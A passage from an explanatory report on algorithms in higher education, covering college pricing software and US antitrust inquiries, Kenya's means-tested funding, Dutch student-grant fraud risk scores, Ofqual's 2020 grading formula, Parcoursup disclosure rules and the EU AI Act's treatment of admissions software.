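| $10,000 | 25% | $10,000 | 4% | $1,600 |
| $20,000 | 40% | $12,000 | 10% | $3,000 |
| $30,000 | 48% | $9,600 | 25% | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | 52% | $5,200 | 60% | $6,000 |

Suppose a college has one $20,000 award left and two students who could receive it, one richer than the other. The college can expect $13,000 in net tuition from the two together if the richer student gets the award, and $8,000 if the poorer student does. To maximise net tuition, it would therefore give the award to the richer student, who doesn't need it, and the poorer student would almost certainly go elsewhere.

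The result depends on the limits the college sets. If the college had plenty of empty places and no cap on awards, the same calculation would lead it to offer her $40,000, because a 60% chance of $10,000 is worth more than a 2% chance of $50,000. It would not do so if teaching an extra student cost more than $10,000. A college that wants to protect poorer students could set aside part of the budget for need-based grants before running the software.

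An award also has to raise the chance of enrolling by enough to pay for itself:

P(a) / P(0) > T / (T − a).

At a price of $50,000, a $20,000 award raises expected revenue only if it multiplies the student's chance of enrolling by more than 1.67. A 10% chance would have to rise above 16.7%. A chance of 60% or more would have to rise above 100%, which is impossible, so the software would never recommend the award on financial grounds, however poor the student was.

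The estimates of P(a) are the weak point, because past awards weren't given at random. Suppose that last year a college offered $20,000 to each of 100 students with offers from rival colleges, and 30 enrolled, when only 10 would have done so without the money. It offered nothing to 100 students who had no other offers, and 50 enrolled. The award tripled enrolment among the students who received it, but a model fitted without data on rival offers could wrongly estimate that awards reduce enrolment, because 30% of students enrolled with an award and 50% without. The most reliable remedy is to vary awards at random among similar students for a year, though a college might find this difficult to explain to parents.

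### The letters of October 2025

In October 2025, the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and two subcommittee chairmen asked whether such software also lets colleges coordinate their prices. They wrote to the consulting firms EAB and Ruffalo Noel Levitz, the College Board, Oracle and the software company Ellucian. The House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), a New York Times article that the committee republished, reports that most colleges hire one of the two consulting firms or a smaller competitor. EAB advertises up to 200 variables for setting an individual student's price, based on data from more than 350 clients. Ruffalo Noel Levitz has over 1,900 clients for services ranging from financial aid to fundraising.

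In their letter to EAB, the House and Senate Judiciary Committees (2025) relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that restrict competition, including on price. Colleges can make such an agreement without talking to each other. If competing colleges give confidential data to the same company and let its software set their prices, the company could be the hub of what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The letter cites lawsuits over software that recommended rents to landlords. In one of them, the court found persuasive evidence of an agreement because each landlord had handed over its data knowing that competitors would have to do the same to use the software.

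The committees asked EAB to describe each product, say what data was used to train its algorithms, disclose whether it used applicants' financial information, and name every college that used the product. They set a deadline of 15 October. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) describes the letter to the College Board in similar terms.

The example of the two students involves no collusion, since a college could do that calculation with its own records. Charging each family as much as it will pay may be objectionable, but it isn't an agreement with a competitor. The antitrust case depends on facts that the letters were meant to establish. According to lawyers quoted in the House Judiciary Committee's republished report, these include whether competing clients end up using pooled data to set prices, and whether the firms update their models with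 that data during the application season. EAB's own advertising gives reason to ask these questions but doesn't contain the answers.

That day, EAB, the College Board and Ellucian were reviewing their letters, Oracle declined to comment, and Ruffalo Noel Levitz did not respond immediately. Georgia Nugent, who has led two colleges and worked at clients of both consulting firms, gave the fullest reply. She said that "we didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said" and that some recommendations had conflicted with her institutions' values. Her experience is evidence that some colleges don't hand over their pricing entirely, but it doesn't show how often others depart from the recommendations.

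Antitrust law can also make it harder to move money from discounts to need-based aid. In 2013 the Justice Department investigated college presidents who had discussed whether they could give less merit aid to students who didn't need it. It dropped the inquiry, but many leaders became wary of discussing the subject. A college that cuts its discounts on its own risks losing students to rivals. In 2019 a settlement with the Justice Department ended rules that had effectively stopped colleges from recruiting each other's students after 1 May. Syracuse University now offers six-figure discounts to teenagers who have already committed to other colleges.

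### Kenya's means test

A government that wants to help the poorest students has to identify them, which is difficult where many families live on farming or informal work. According to Education Profiles' *Financing for equity in higher education*, Kenya's Means Testing Instrument addresses this by estimating a student's need from proxies, which are characteristics that tend to go with poverty.

Kenya's government had promised to pay 80% of a standard cost for every student placed in a public university, but it never paid that much. The High Court of Kenya's *Kenya Human Rights Commission & 3 others v Attorney General* (2024) records evidence from the Higher Education Loans Board (HELB) that funding peaked at 66.4% of that cost in 2017–18 and fell to 48% in 2022–23. In May 2023, President William Ruto announced a new system for students starting that year, in which each student's scholarship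 and loan would depend on need.

The judgment lists the factors that the instrument weighs, including the student's gender, type of course, whether the student has lost one or both parents, whether their previous school was public or private, and what the family spends on educating other children. The *New Funding Model* (2024), from Kenya's Ministry of Education, also lists household income, the poverty rate where the family lives, disability and the number of dependants. Course type seems out of place, since it may reflect what the government wants people to study as much as what their families can afford. The ministry calls the weights scientific but doesn't give them.

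The original plan had four levels of need. By August 2024 there were five bands:

| Band | Estimated household income per month (shillings) | Scholarship | Tuition loan | Household share | Household's bill for medicine (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5,995 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 30,600 |
| 2 | 5,995–23,670 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 61,200 |
| 3 | 23,671–70,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 122,400 |
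| 4 | 70,001–119,999 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 183,600 |
| 5 | Above 120,000 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 244,800 |

Medicine costs 612,000 shillings a year. Students also receive between 40,000 and 60,000 shillings for living costs, with the most going to band 1.

The bands create large jumps in what families pay, even if the income estimates are perfect. A family earning 23,670 shillings a month, or about 284,000 a year, would pay 22% of its income for a child studying medicine. If income alone decided the band, one more shilling a month would double the bill to 43% of the family's income. A family earning 120,000 a month would pay 17%. If the instrument put the first family in band 4 by mistake, the bill would be 65% of its income. A sliding scale would avoid the jumps and reduce the effect of small errors in the estimates.

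Students at several universities soon complained of this kind of mistake. The Star's *Why the current needs-based university funding model fell short* (2026) reports that the instrument classed some vulnerable students as financially stable and that protests followed. Emmanuel Manyasa, who runs the education research group Usawa Agenda, told the newspaper that the government had introduced the instrument before properly checking whether it could assess students' circumstances. Another educationist blamed applicants who lied on their forms. HELB had told the High Court that it had agreements to share data with the tax authority, the national health insurer, the phone company Safaricom and others. Those agreements should have made some lies easier to catch.

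HELB also told the court that it had used and improved the instrument since 1995 and that the instrument was scientifically tested. Long use is weak evidence of accuracy, because families placed in the wrong band go unnoticed unless someone checks. A proper test would involve visiting a random sample of families, measuring their income and spending carefully, and counting how many the instrument had placed too high or too low. The ministry's 2024 document contains no such figures. When Mwananchi, an East African news site, reported that 125,893 of the 153,275 students admitted in one intake had applied for funding, the agencies had not yet released the number in each band.

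### Court rulings and a planned replacement

Justice Chacha Mwita of the High Court ruled against the system on 20 December 2024. He held that it was discriminatory, conflicted with the Universities Act, lacked adequate public consultation, and violated the legitimate expectations of students who had chosen courses under the old rules. He prohibited the government from using the system until it complied with the law.

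Some of the judge's points about discrimination concern bad proxies. He objected most strongly to using the type of school a student had attended, because many parents who pay for private schools make sacrifices to do so and are not well off. He also noted that a family in an area officially classed as marginalised may be richer than one elsewhere, and that nobody had defined "household" income. Better data and clearer definitions could resolve many of these objections. But he also objected to dividing students by their families' finances at all, when the old system had treated everyone alike, and that objection would apply to even a perfectly accurate means test.

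*Blow to Ruto as court declines to lift orders quashing varsity funding* (Muthoni, 2025) reports that Mwita refused the government's request to suspend the High Court's orders. On 26 March 2025, however, the Court of Appeal allowed the system to continue until it decided the government's appeal. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that the court gave officials 14 days to publicise how the funding worked. The Elimu Bora Working Group, one of the groups that brought the case, says the court also required an appeals mechanism for students. The group accused Ruto of misrepresenting this temporary ruling as a finding that the system was lawful.

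In July 2026 Ruto gave up on the policy, saying it had left some poor students unable to take courses such as medicine because their families couldn't pay their share. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) quotes his promise of "full funding" for every student with a place, whatever their background. The Tertiary Education Placement and Funding Bill went to a National Assembly committee the following month. It would create a single authority to take over the work of HELB and two other funding bodies, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) report on the Bill.

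"Full funding" may not mean free tuition. Nyaundi's *All university students to shift to new loan-based funding model* describes the plan as loan-based, so students might avoid an upfront bill by taking on more debt. Universal funding would remove the risk of putting a student in the wrong band, but it would spend money on families who could have paid. Manyasa doubts that the government can afford this, since it already owes public universities about 21 billion shillings.

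Ruto had wanted Parliament to act before universities reopened in September. Kihaki reports in *Ruto challenge MPs to fast-track Tertiary Education Funding Bill* that Parliament had not passed the Bill when Ruto again pressed members to speed it up. The means test stays in force until Parliament approves a replacement, and HELB has invited continuing students to apply for 2026–27 loans.

### Dutch checks on students living away from home

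Governments also use models after they have paid a grant, to decide which claims to investigate. The worst mistake is to penalise an honest student. In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can receive about €200 a month more than those who live at home, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The student finance agency, DUO, used risk scores to look for students who claimed the higher grant while living with their parents.

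According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), a student's risk score was higher if she was in vocational education, lived close to her parents, or was young. DUO's investigators then decided whom to check, and some checks involved visiting the student's home or talking to neighbours. Living with a brother or an aunt also counted as a potential risk, although these students were entitled to the higher grant.

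The criteria do not include ethnic origin. But if students from one group are more often in vocational education or live nearer their parents, they will get higher scores on average and face more checks. The accountancy firm PwC investigated and concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter from the minister to parliament, confirms that students with a migration background were among the groups disproportionately likely to be checked. The government apologised.

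The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO's criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, DataGuidance reports, and DUO never evaluated how well the algorithm worked. Each criterion sounds plausible. For example, someone whose parents live nearby can easily pretend to have moved out.

When investigators use past experience to decide whom to check, the results can seem to confirm that experience. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 students and 3% of each group make false claims. If DUO checks 1,000 students in the first group and 200 in the second, it will catch about 30 in the first and six in the second. Investigators will see five times as many offenders from the first group, even though the groups are equally honest. Checking some students at random would have revealed the equal rates and shown whether selecting students by risk score caught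 more false claims than selecting them by chance.

DUO also lacked the data to see which students its checks affected. After journalists reported in 2023 that students with a migration background were overrepresented among those accused, DUO commissioned an outside study, which appeared in March 2024 without national statistics on students' origins. Algorithm Audit, which wrote a follow-up, received those statistics that May. Statistics Netherlands had supplied figures by group for different stages of the process in five years between 2014 and 2022, so Algorithm Audit could examine the score and the investigators' choices separately. Then-minister Robbert Dijkgraaf had already stopped the use of the algorithm. In *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), Amnesty International called for strict regulation of all such risk profiling.

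The discrimination undermined even cases in which DUO may have been right about the student. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a court in Overijssel ruled in October 2024 that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process, and that it could not use the evidence in that case.

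The government then decided to repay everyone whom DUO had fined or ordered to return grant money since 2012. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* puts the cost at €61 million for around 10,000 people, or about €6,100 each. Some of them had presumably broken the rules, but the state no longer had a fair way to tell which. In February 2025 the ministry made the first payments, a total of €200,000 to several dozen people, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025).

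In April 2026 the government added compensation for the checks themselves. DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* reports that it covers discriminatory checks between 2012 and 2023. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* puts the maximum at €2,000 per person and the total set aside at €80 million. That is enough to pay 40,000 people the maximum, four times the number receiving repayments, so the government apparently expects claims from many students whom DUO investigated but never fined.

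## Explaining decisions and letting applicants contest them

Protests, journalists and court cases exposed the mistakes in Kenya and the Netherlands, but only after many students had lost money or a place on a course they wanted. A student who can contest her own result may get it corrected much sooner.

To contest a decision, an applicant has to know that a model played a part in it, or she won't think to ask. She also needs to know the rule the model followed, what data it had about her and why it produced that result in her case. Someone has to be able to change the result soon enough for her to take up the place.

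Having only some of the means to understand and contest a decision may not help applicants much. Kenyan families knew roughly what went into the means test but not the weights, so they couldn't tell whether they had been put in the wrong band. An applicant to St George's could have checked every line of her form without finding an error, because the problem was how the program used her surname. England's 2020 exam grades and France's admissions platform are useful test cases because the authorities published a good deal but left students little they could contest.

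### How Ofqual calculated grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19. These included A levels, which pupils usually take in three subjects at 18 and which universities use to decide whom to admit. The exam regulator, Ofqual, still had to produce grades, and the education secretary told it to keep results broadly in line with earlier years.

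For each subject, schools sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, along with a rank order of the pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the exam boards turned these into final grades:

1. They took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and calculated the share of pupils who had reached each grade.
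2. They compared this year's pupils with the earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. National records showed how often students with similar GCSE results had gone on to get each A-level grade.
3. If this year's pupils had better GCSE results than the earlier ones, the boards raised the school's predicted grades. If they had worse results, the boards lowered them.
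4. They gave out the predicted grades in the teachers' rank order, starting from the top.
5. They gave each pupil a notional mark based on that position, then set national cut-offs so that results across the country matched the prediction for the subject.

For each grade, the third step used the formula

P = c + r × (q − p),

where P is the predicted share of pupils reaching that grade or better, and c is the share who had done so in the past. The national records gave a prediction q for this year's pupils and p for the earlier ones. The boards couldn't find GCSE results for everybody, so r reduced the adjustment when many were missing.

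The teachers' own grades don't appear in this formula. They counted only in small classes, where past results are a poor guide. Ofqual measured size as

n = 1 / (0.5 / this year's entries + 0.5 / all past entries in the data).

If n was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the boards used only the statistical prediction, and in between they blended the two. For a school that entered the same number of pupils every year, n was one and a half times that number. The boards would therefore use the teachers' grades alone if such a school entered three pupils a year, and would ignore them if it entered more than ten.

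### One strong pupil in a class of 20

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year for an A level, and none of the last 60 got an A*, the top grade. This year's class is like the earlier ones, except that a pupil with GCSE results in the top tenth nationally takes the place of someone from the fifth tenth. Her teacher ranks her first and expects her to get an A*. The exam boards have GCSE results for everyone in the class, so r is 1.

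In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of students in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. In a class of 20, replacing a student from the fifth tenth with one from the top tenth raises the predicted share of A*s by (36.1 − 0.5) / 20, or 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for every grade.

| Grade or better | Past results | Adjustment (points) | Prediction | Prediction in pupils | Pupils |
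|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0.36 | 0 |
| A | 10% | +3.6 | 13.6% | 2.72 | 3 |
| B | 30% | +3.4 | 33.4% | 6.68 | 7 |
| C | 60% | +2.0 | 62.0% | 12.40 | 12 |
| D | 85% | +0.7 | 85.7% | 17.13 | 17 |
| E | 95% | +0.1 | 95.1% | 19.02 | 19 |

She gets an A because the class's predicted number of A*s was 0.36, and it needed at least 0.5 to receive one. Her GCSE results raise other pupils' grades instead. Past results alone would have given the class two As and four Bs, but with her in it, the pupil ranked third moves up to an A and the pupil ranked seventh moves up to a B. If the class had contained a second pupil as strong as her, it would have received one A*, which would have gone to whichever of the two the teacher ranked first.

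She could still have got an A* if the boards had lowered the national cut-off. Her notional mark works out at 594, and an A* started at 600 before the final adjustment, so a drop of about six marks would have been enough. That would have depended on results across the country, not on anything she had done.

The pupil ranked 20th fails, whatever the teacher expected, because one in 20 of the school's earlier pupils failed. At a school with three pupils a year, pupils would have received their teachers' grades.

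### Why Ofqual didn't simply use teachers' grades

Teachers' grades would have raised results by much more than in any previous year. Under them, 37.7% of entries would have received an A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019, and 13.9% would have received an A*, compared with 7.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. This is a natural way to estimate one pupil's grade, but it raises results overall because some pupils have a bad day every year.

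Schools also differed in how generously they graded. If one school gave every pupil the benefit of the doubt and another tried to predict the real results, pupils at the second would lose university places to equally good pupils at the first. This is a strong argument for some adjustment. But a method can correctly predict that three pupils in a class will do worse than their teacher hopes without identifying which three. Exams would have shown which ones, but in 2020 the rank order of pupils decided it before they had a chance to sit an exam.

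Ofqual tested the method on the 2019 exams, whose results it already knew. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of students, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject. Being within one grade is a generous standard for university admissions, since a student who gets a B instead of an A can lose a place. The test also assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, so any mistakes in teachers' 2020 rankings would have lowered the accuracy.

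Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is uncertain too. It found that the method produced exactly correct grades about as often as normal marking produces the grade a senior examiner would have given. This is a fair comparison of accuracy, but a pupil who doubts an exam mark can ask for a review of her script, and in 2020 there were no scripts to review.

The final calculation lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised about 2%. It lowered 3.5% of all grades by two grades or more. In its summary, Ofqual instead emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's.

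### Small classes and private schools

Teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in classes small enough to use them outright did better. About 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin had classes that small, and the share of Latin students getting an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than Ofqual's national prediction. In psychology, where only 8% had classes that small, the difference was 0.5 points.

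At private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools had started much higher, so their proportional increase was about 11%, close to the comprehensives' increase of about 10%. The colleges, which often teach large groups, clearly had the smallest proportional increase.

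Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the regulator had known about the problem and found no solution. He wrote in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that adjusting grades still reduced private schools' advantage overall, and that Ofqual's checks found it did not widen the attainment gap. Both claims may be true, but the comparison is with using teachers' grades for everybody. A college student was more likely to compare her result with that of someone in a class of four.

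### Appeals and the withdrawal

*Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification*, guidance published before schools submitted their grades, said that pupils could not appeal against a teacher's grade or ranking. One reason was that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge. Another was that pupils would need to see the information beforehand, and Ofqual wanted to protect teachers from pressure. Schools therefore had to keep grades and ranks secret until results day, and an exemption in data protection law covered requests to see them.

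The guidance also argued that moving one pupil up the ranking would affect others, who would then need a right of appeal. Universities with a fixed number of places have the same problem. One answer is to give the successful appellant an extra place or a higher grade without taking anything from anyone else, though this becomes harder if many appeals succeed.

A week before the A-level results, *Appeal arrangements for AS, A levels and GCSEs* (2020) set out the final rules. Schools could appeal if they or an exam board had made an administrative mistake, or if they could show that earlier pupils were a poor guide to this year's. Examples included a single-sex school that had begun admitting both sexes, a fire or flood that had affected one year's results, and pupils of unusually high or low ability. The strong pupil's school in the invented class could therefore have appealed for her, but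 she could not have appealed herself. Pupils who suspected bias could complain, but FE Week reports that Ofqual treated these complaints as allegations of malpractice, not appeals.

Taylor told MPs that the problem of bright students in historically weak schools affected about 0.2% of grades. That would be roughly 1,400 A-level grades. Ofqual couldn't tell in advance which of them it should change, so it relied on appeals to find them. This left schools to deal with a known fault in the method through appeals in August, when pupils needed their grades to take up university places.

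In the last days before the results, the government added another route of appeal, based on mock exam grades. Schools Week reports that this route was dropped along with the grading method. Four days after the results came out on 13 August, Taylor (2020) apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* and announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. As a result, at least 37.7% of grades were A or above.

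The withdrawal helped everyone whose grade the method had lowered. Pupils whose schools had been strict with their estimates gained little. The decision they might now want to contest was a teacher's judgement, and they still couldn't appeal against that.

Taylor concluded that "a 'better' algorithm would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable". This conclusion suits the people who designed the algorithm, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models, which gives it some support. Taylor thought people would not trust any method that gave them no chance to affect their own result in a fair test. Ofqual had planned autumn exams for disappointed pupils, but most could not sit them in time to take up that year's university place.

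England did well at giving notice and publishing the rule, but pupils could not see the grades or ranks their teachers had given them until it was too late to correct them. Grades were lowered largely because of how other pupils at the school had performed in earlier years, and only the school could ask for a change.

### The two stages of Parcoursup

Parcoursup, the French platform with the quotas for scholarship holders, works in two stages. Each programme first ranks its own applicants. A national procedure then takes these rankings, applies the quotas and sends out offers. The government has published the national procedure, including its code, but applicants cannot learn from it why a programme ranked one person 50th and another 500th.

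Commissions of teaching staff produce the rankings. They set their own criteria within a national framework and may use software to help. Many French commentators call these tools "local algorithms", though the term covers anything that processes files by a fixed rule, not only trained models.

In 2018 the student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for its local algorithms and their source code. The university didn't reply, which counts as a refusal under French law, and the local administrative court rejected the union's challenge. In January 2020 the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, granted UNEF's request to refer the constitutional question to the Constitutional Council.

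The law at issue protected the secrecy of the commissions' deliberations. The Conseil d'État had read it to mean that only applicants could learn how a programme had assessed them, and only after the programme had decided. UNEF's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020) that this reading confused the formula with the deliberations. Staff set the formula before they discuss any applicants, he said, so publishing it would not reveal what they said about a particular applicant.

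The Conseil constitutionnel accepted only part of this in its *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020). It upheld the law and agreed that secrecy protected the commissions' independence. It added that a programme may not decide on an application by algorithm alone, because the commission and the head of the institution must assess its merits. But it held that keeping the criteria from the public permanently would be disproportionate. Every programme must therefore publish the criteria it used, and report how far it relied on an algorithm, once the national procedure ends each year.

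UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) described the decision as ending opacity and creating a right of access to the algorithms. This overstates the decision, since a programme can comply without releasing a formula or code. Outsiders did gain the right to know which criteria a programme had applied. But the decision came more than 16 months after the university's refusal, too late to help anyone who had applied in 2018.

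### What French programmes publish

Before applying, students can see on a programme's page what knowledge and skills it expects and the general criteria for judging applications. After a refusal, they can ask for the criteria and methods the programme used, the weight it gave each criterion and the academic reasons for the decision. They can also challenge the refusal in an administrative court, though the court might not rule before term starts.

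In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government said that programmes publish more than 11,000 annual reports each year, which anyone can read on the programmes' pages. It also confirmed that commissions can still withhold other documents, including any algorithms.

Opinions differ on whether this is enough. A July 2020 parliamentary report, which the government quoted in another reply to the Assemblée nationale, found that the new rules struck a balance. In a question there, an MP cited the national audit office's criticism that the process still lacked transparency, and complained that applicants had no estimate of their chances. The government responded to such criticism in a further exchange there, saying that teachers examine every file and that no algorithm makes the offers.

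That answer would be more convincing with figures on how often commissions change the order their software suggests. A French commission that ranks thousands of files with a formula and then adjusts a few rankings by hand could truthfully say that people made the decision.

### Code, criteria and individual reasons

A hypothetical programme in France illustrates what each kind of disclosure can reveal. Applicants receive marks out of 20 for maths, French and their teachers' comments. Maths counts for 60% of the total score, and the other two count for 20% each.

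| Applicant | Maths | French | Comments | Score with these weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12 | 16 | 16 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Last to get an offer | 15 | 12 | 12 | 13.8 | 13.0 |

A report listing the three criteria would be accurate under either set of weights, even though the weights decide which applicant gets the offer. Knowing that teachers' comments count would help next year's applicants, but it wouldn't help this applicant contest her refusal.

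If a rejected applicant asks for the reasons behind her own decision, she can learn the model's weights. Suppose she then finds that someone typed 16 for her comments instead of 18. Her correct score is 14.0, which should have got her the offer. To discover this, she needs the weights, her own data and the score of the last person to get an offer. Because places are limited, she can't tell whether a mistake mattered unless the explanation includes that last score.

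The code would let a researcher who had never applied see the weights and how the programme breaks ties or treats a missing mark. Gutiérrez David (2023) argues in *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes* that such access helps outsiders find faults in public systems. The article's examples include Ofqual and Italy's education ministry, and it treats technical specifications and independent audits as useful alongside source code. But code can't show what a commission later changed by hand, and it contains no applicant data, so it would not have revealed the typing mistake.

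None of these three would show whether a system treats groups differently. In England, the evidence that private schools had gained most came from Ofqual's own published tables of results by type of school. An explanation of one pupil's grade could not have revealed that, and neither could the formula without data on class sizes and teachers' grades.

Trained models are harder to explain. A department using a system like GRADE could give an applicant its weights and her data, and she could at least recalculate her score. A language model that scores an essay has billions of adjustable numbers, which would mean nothing to her. It can write a reason for its score, as Purdue's did, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the score. A more reliable check is to change one detail and score the application again, as Collier did at St George's. Universities could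 offer to do this for applicants who appeal.

### Opinions before and after a result

People who build or buy these systems often promise that the systems will treat everybody alike, which may appeal to students. *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* surveyed 304 students at a large German university about decisions in higher education. The students rated algorithms above human decision-makers for the fairness of both the process and the results. Those who thought an algorithmic system was unfair in either respect were more inclined to protest against it, and those who thought the process was unfair were also more inclined to leave.

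The survey covered only students who already had a place, so it left out the people with most reason to object. Ofqual's experience suggests that this omission matters. When Ofqual consulted on its aims for adjusting grades, 89% of respondents agreed with them, and Taylor says the teaching unions supported the approach. Support collapsed once people saw their own grades. Taylor's explanation was that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and change their minds when it affects them.

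The later reaction was still reasonable. A pupil can agree that grades need adjusting without agreeing to fail because someone at her school failed two years ago. At North Carolina, too, the complaints came only after applicants and parents learned about the essay software. A university that wants to know whether applicants will accept a system should ask people it has rejected, and show them the explanation they would receive.

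### Whether publishing a rule invites gaming

The usual objection to publishing a rule is that applicants will change their behaviour to suit it. Whether this does harm depends on the input. If a programme announces that maths counts for 60%, some applicants will work harder at maths, which the programme presumably wants. But if a rubric gives credit for naming a member of the faculty, as Purdue's did, everyone will name one, and the programme can no longer use that input to distinguish good applicants from weak ones.

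Keeping such a rule secret mostly limits gaming to people with inside knowledge. Families who can pay for a former admissions officer's advice will hear about it, as will pupils at schools that send many people to the same university. Publishing the rule removes that advantage. It may also make the model less accurate, but a criterion that becomes worthless once applicants know about it was probably a weak measure of merit.

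Ireland publishes its whole points system. Applicants can choose subjects in which they expect high marks, but they still have to earn the points in exams. Rules that rely on exam results are therefore safer to publish than rules that reward phrases in an essay or activities that nobody checks.

Schools can game a rule as well. In 2020 some people feared that schools would place private candidates, who sit exams at a school without being taught there, low in the rank order so that the school's own pupils got better grades. Ofqual changed the method so that the exam boards calculated everyone else's grades first and then fitted the private candidates in around them. Schools could no longer gain by ranking private candidates low, and the change worked because Ofqual told schools about it.

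Delaying publication can also make it harder for applicants to game the criteria. The French rule requires programmes to publish their criteria only after the year's procedure has ended, so nobody can use the report to alter an application already under review. The protection is limited, because next year's applicants can read the report and the criteria may not change much. Applicants who need the information sooner have to ask for it.

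Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud checks, where someone who knows exactly what triggers an investigation can avoid it. But the Dutch grant checks show the risk of leaving such criteria to the agency alone. An independent auditor could test the criteria without publishing them, and the agency could still tell each student it investigates what it suspects and how to respond. In admissions and scholarships, most applicants are trying to show what they can do, so a university should have to explain why a particular detail needs to stay secret. Even if it withholds details from the public, it can give a rejected applicant her own data, the weights and the score she needed.

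## Legal duties and outside oversight in different countries

A university's duty to give applicants any of this information depends on local law and on whom that law holds responsible for the ranking. The university usually has to answer to the applicant because it made the decision, even if it bought the model. The supplier may have to answer for how it built and described the software. Where the state sets the formula, as Kenya did with its means test, the state has to defend it.

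Dividing responsibility between a university and its supplier can leave a gap in accountability. The university may be unable to explain a score because the supplier keeps its method secret, while the supplier can point out that it did not make the admissions decisions.

### Why the EU treats admissions software as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts its strictest duties on others that it classes as high-risk. One high-risk use is determining admission to educational institutions at any level. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a guide to this part of the Act, explains that such systems can shape a person's career and ability to earn a living, and can repeat past discrimination. Its examples of high-risk systems include software that evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores, and software that uses a family's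 income, expenses and size to decide who is eligible for a scholarship.

The Commission counts the scholarship software because financial help can determine whether someone is able to study at all. That reasoning fits need-based aid much better than it fits a discount for a student whose family could pay the full price, so it's unclear whether enrolment management software counts.

Having people make the final decision, as American universities usually say they do, would not take a system out of the high-risk class under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

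However, the Act covers only AI, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Ireland's points formula therefore falls outside it, and weights that a French admissions commission chooses by hand probably do too. Franglen's program at St George's might also have fallen outside it, since he adjusted it by hand. Discrimination law would still apply to all of these.

### Which tools are exempt

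A system used in admissions can be exempt from the high-risk class if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a human assessment. The European Commission's examples are translating documents, extracting data from transcripts, separating undergraduate from graduate applications, and reviewing a committee's decisions afterwards. Georgia Tech's transcript reader would probably be exempt if a European university used it.

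These exemptions don't cover most ranking models. A system on the high-risk list never qualifies for an exemption if it profiles people, according to the rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance or economic situation. A model that predicts whether applicants will finish a degree profiles them, even if staff use the prediction only to decide which files to open first.

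Summaries are harder to classify because they may only organise information, such as a list of an applicant's courses, or may start to assess her, for example by describing her as a weak candidate. A supplier that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to the authorities on request.

Some of this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May, three months after the legal deadline for final guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expected the final version by the end of 2026, but even that version won't bind the courts.

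### What suppliers and universities will have to do

The Act calls the supplier the provider and the university the deployer. The table shows their main duties for a high-risk admissions system.

| Subject | Provider | University |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Find and reduce them throughout the system's life | Assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use |
| Data | Use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias | Make sure that any data it feeds in suits the purpose |
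| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can override it | Assign trained staff who have the authority to do so |
| Information | State the system's accuracy and limits | Tell applicants about the system, and explain its role in a decision if they ask |

The provider of an admissions system can itself certify that the system meets the requirements, so the first outsider to examine it may be a regulator responding to a complaint.

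A university that builds its own model is also the provider and takes on both sets of duties. Secure Privacy points out that the same happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. A European university that copied Purdue's method and told a chatbot to score admission applications could become the provider of an admissions system, even though OpenAI trained the model. A small admissions office might not realise that writing a prompt could have this effect.

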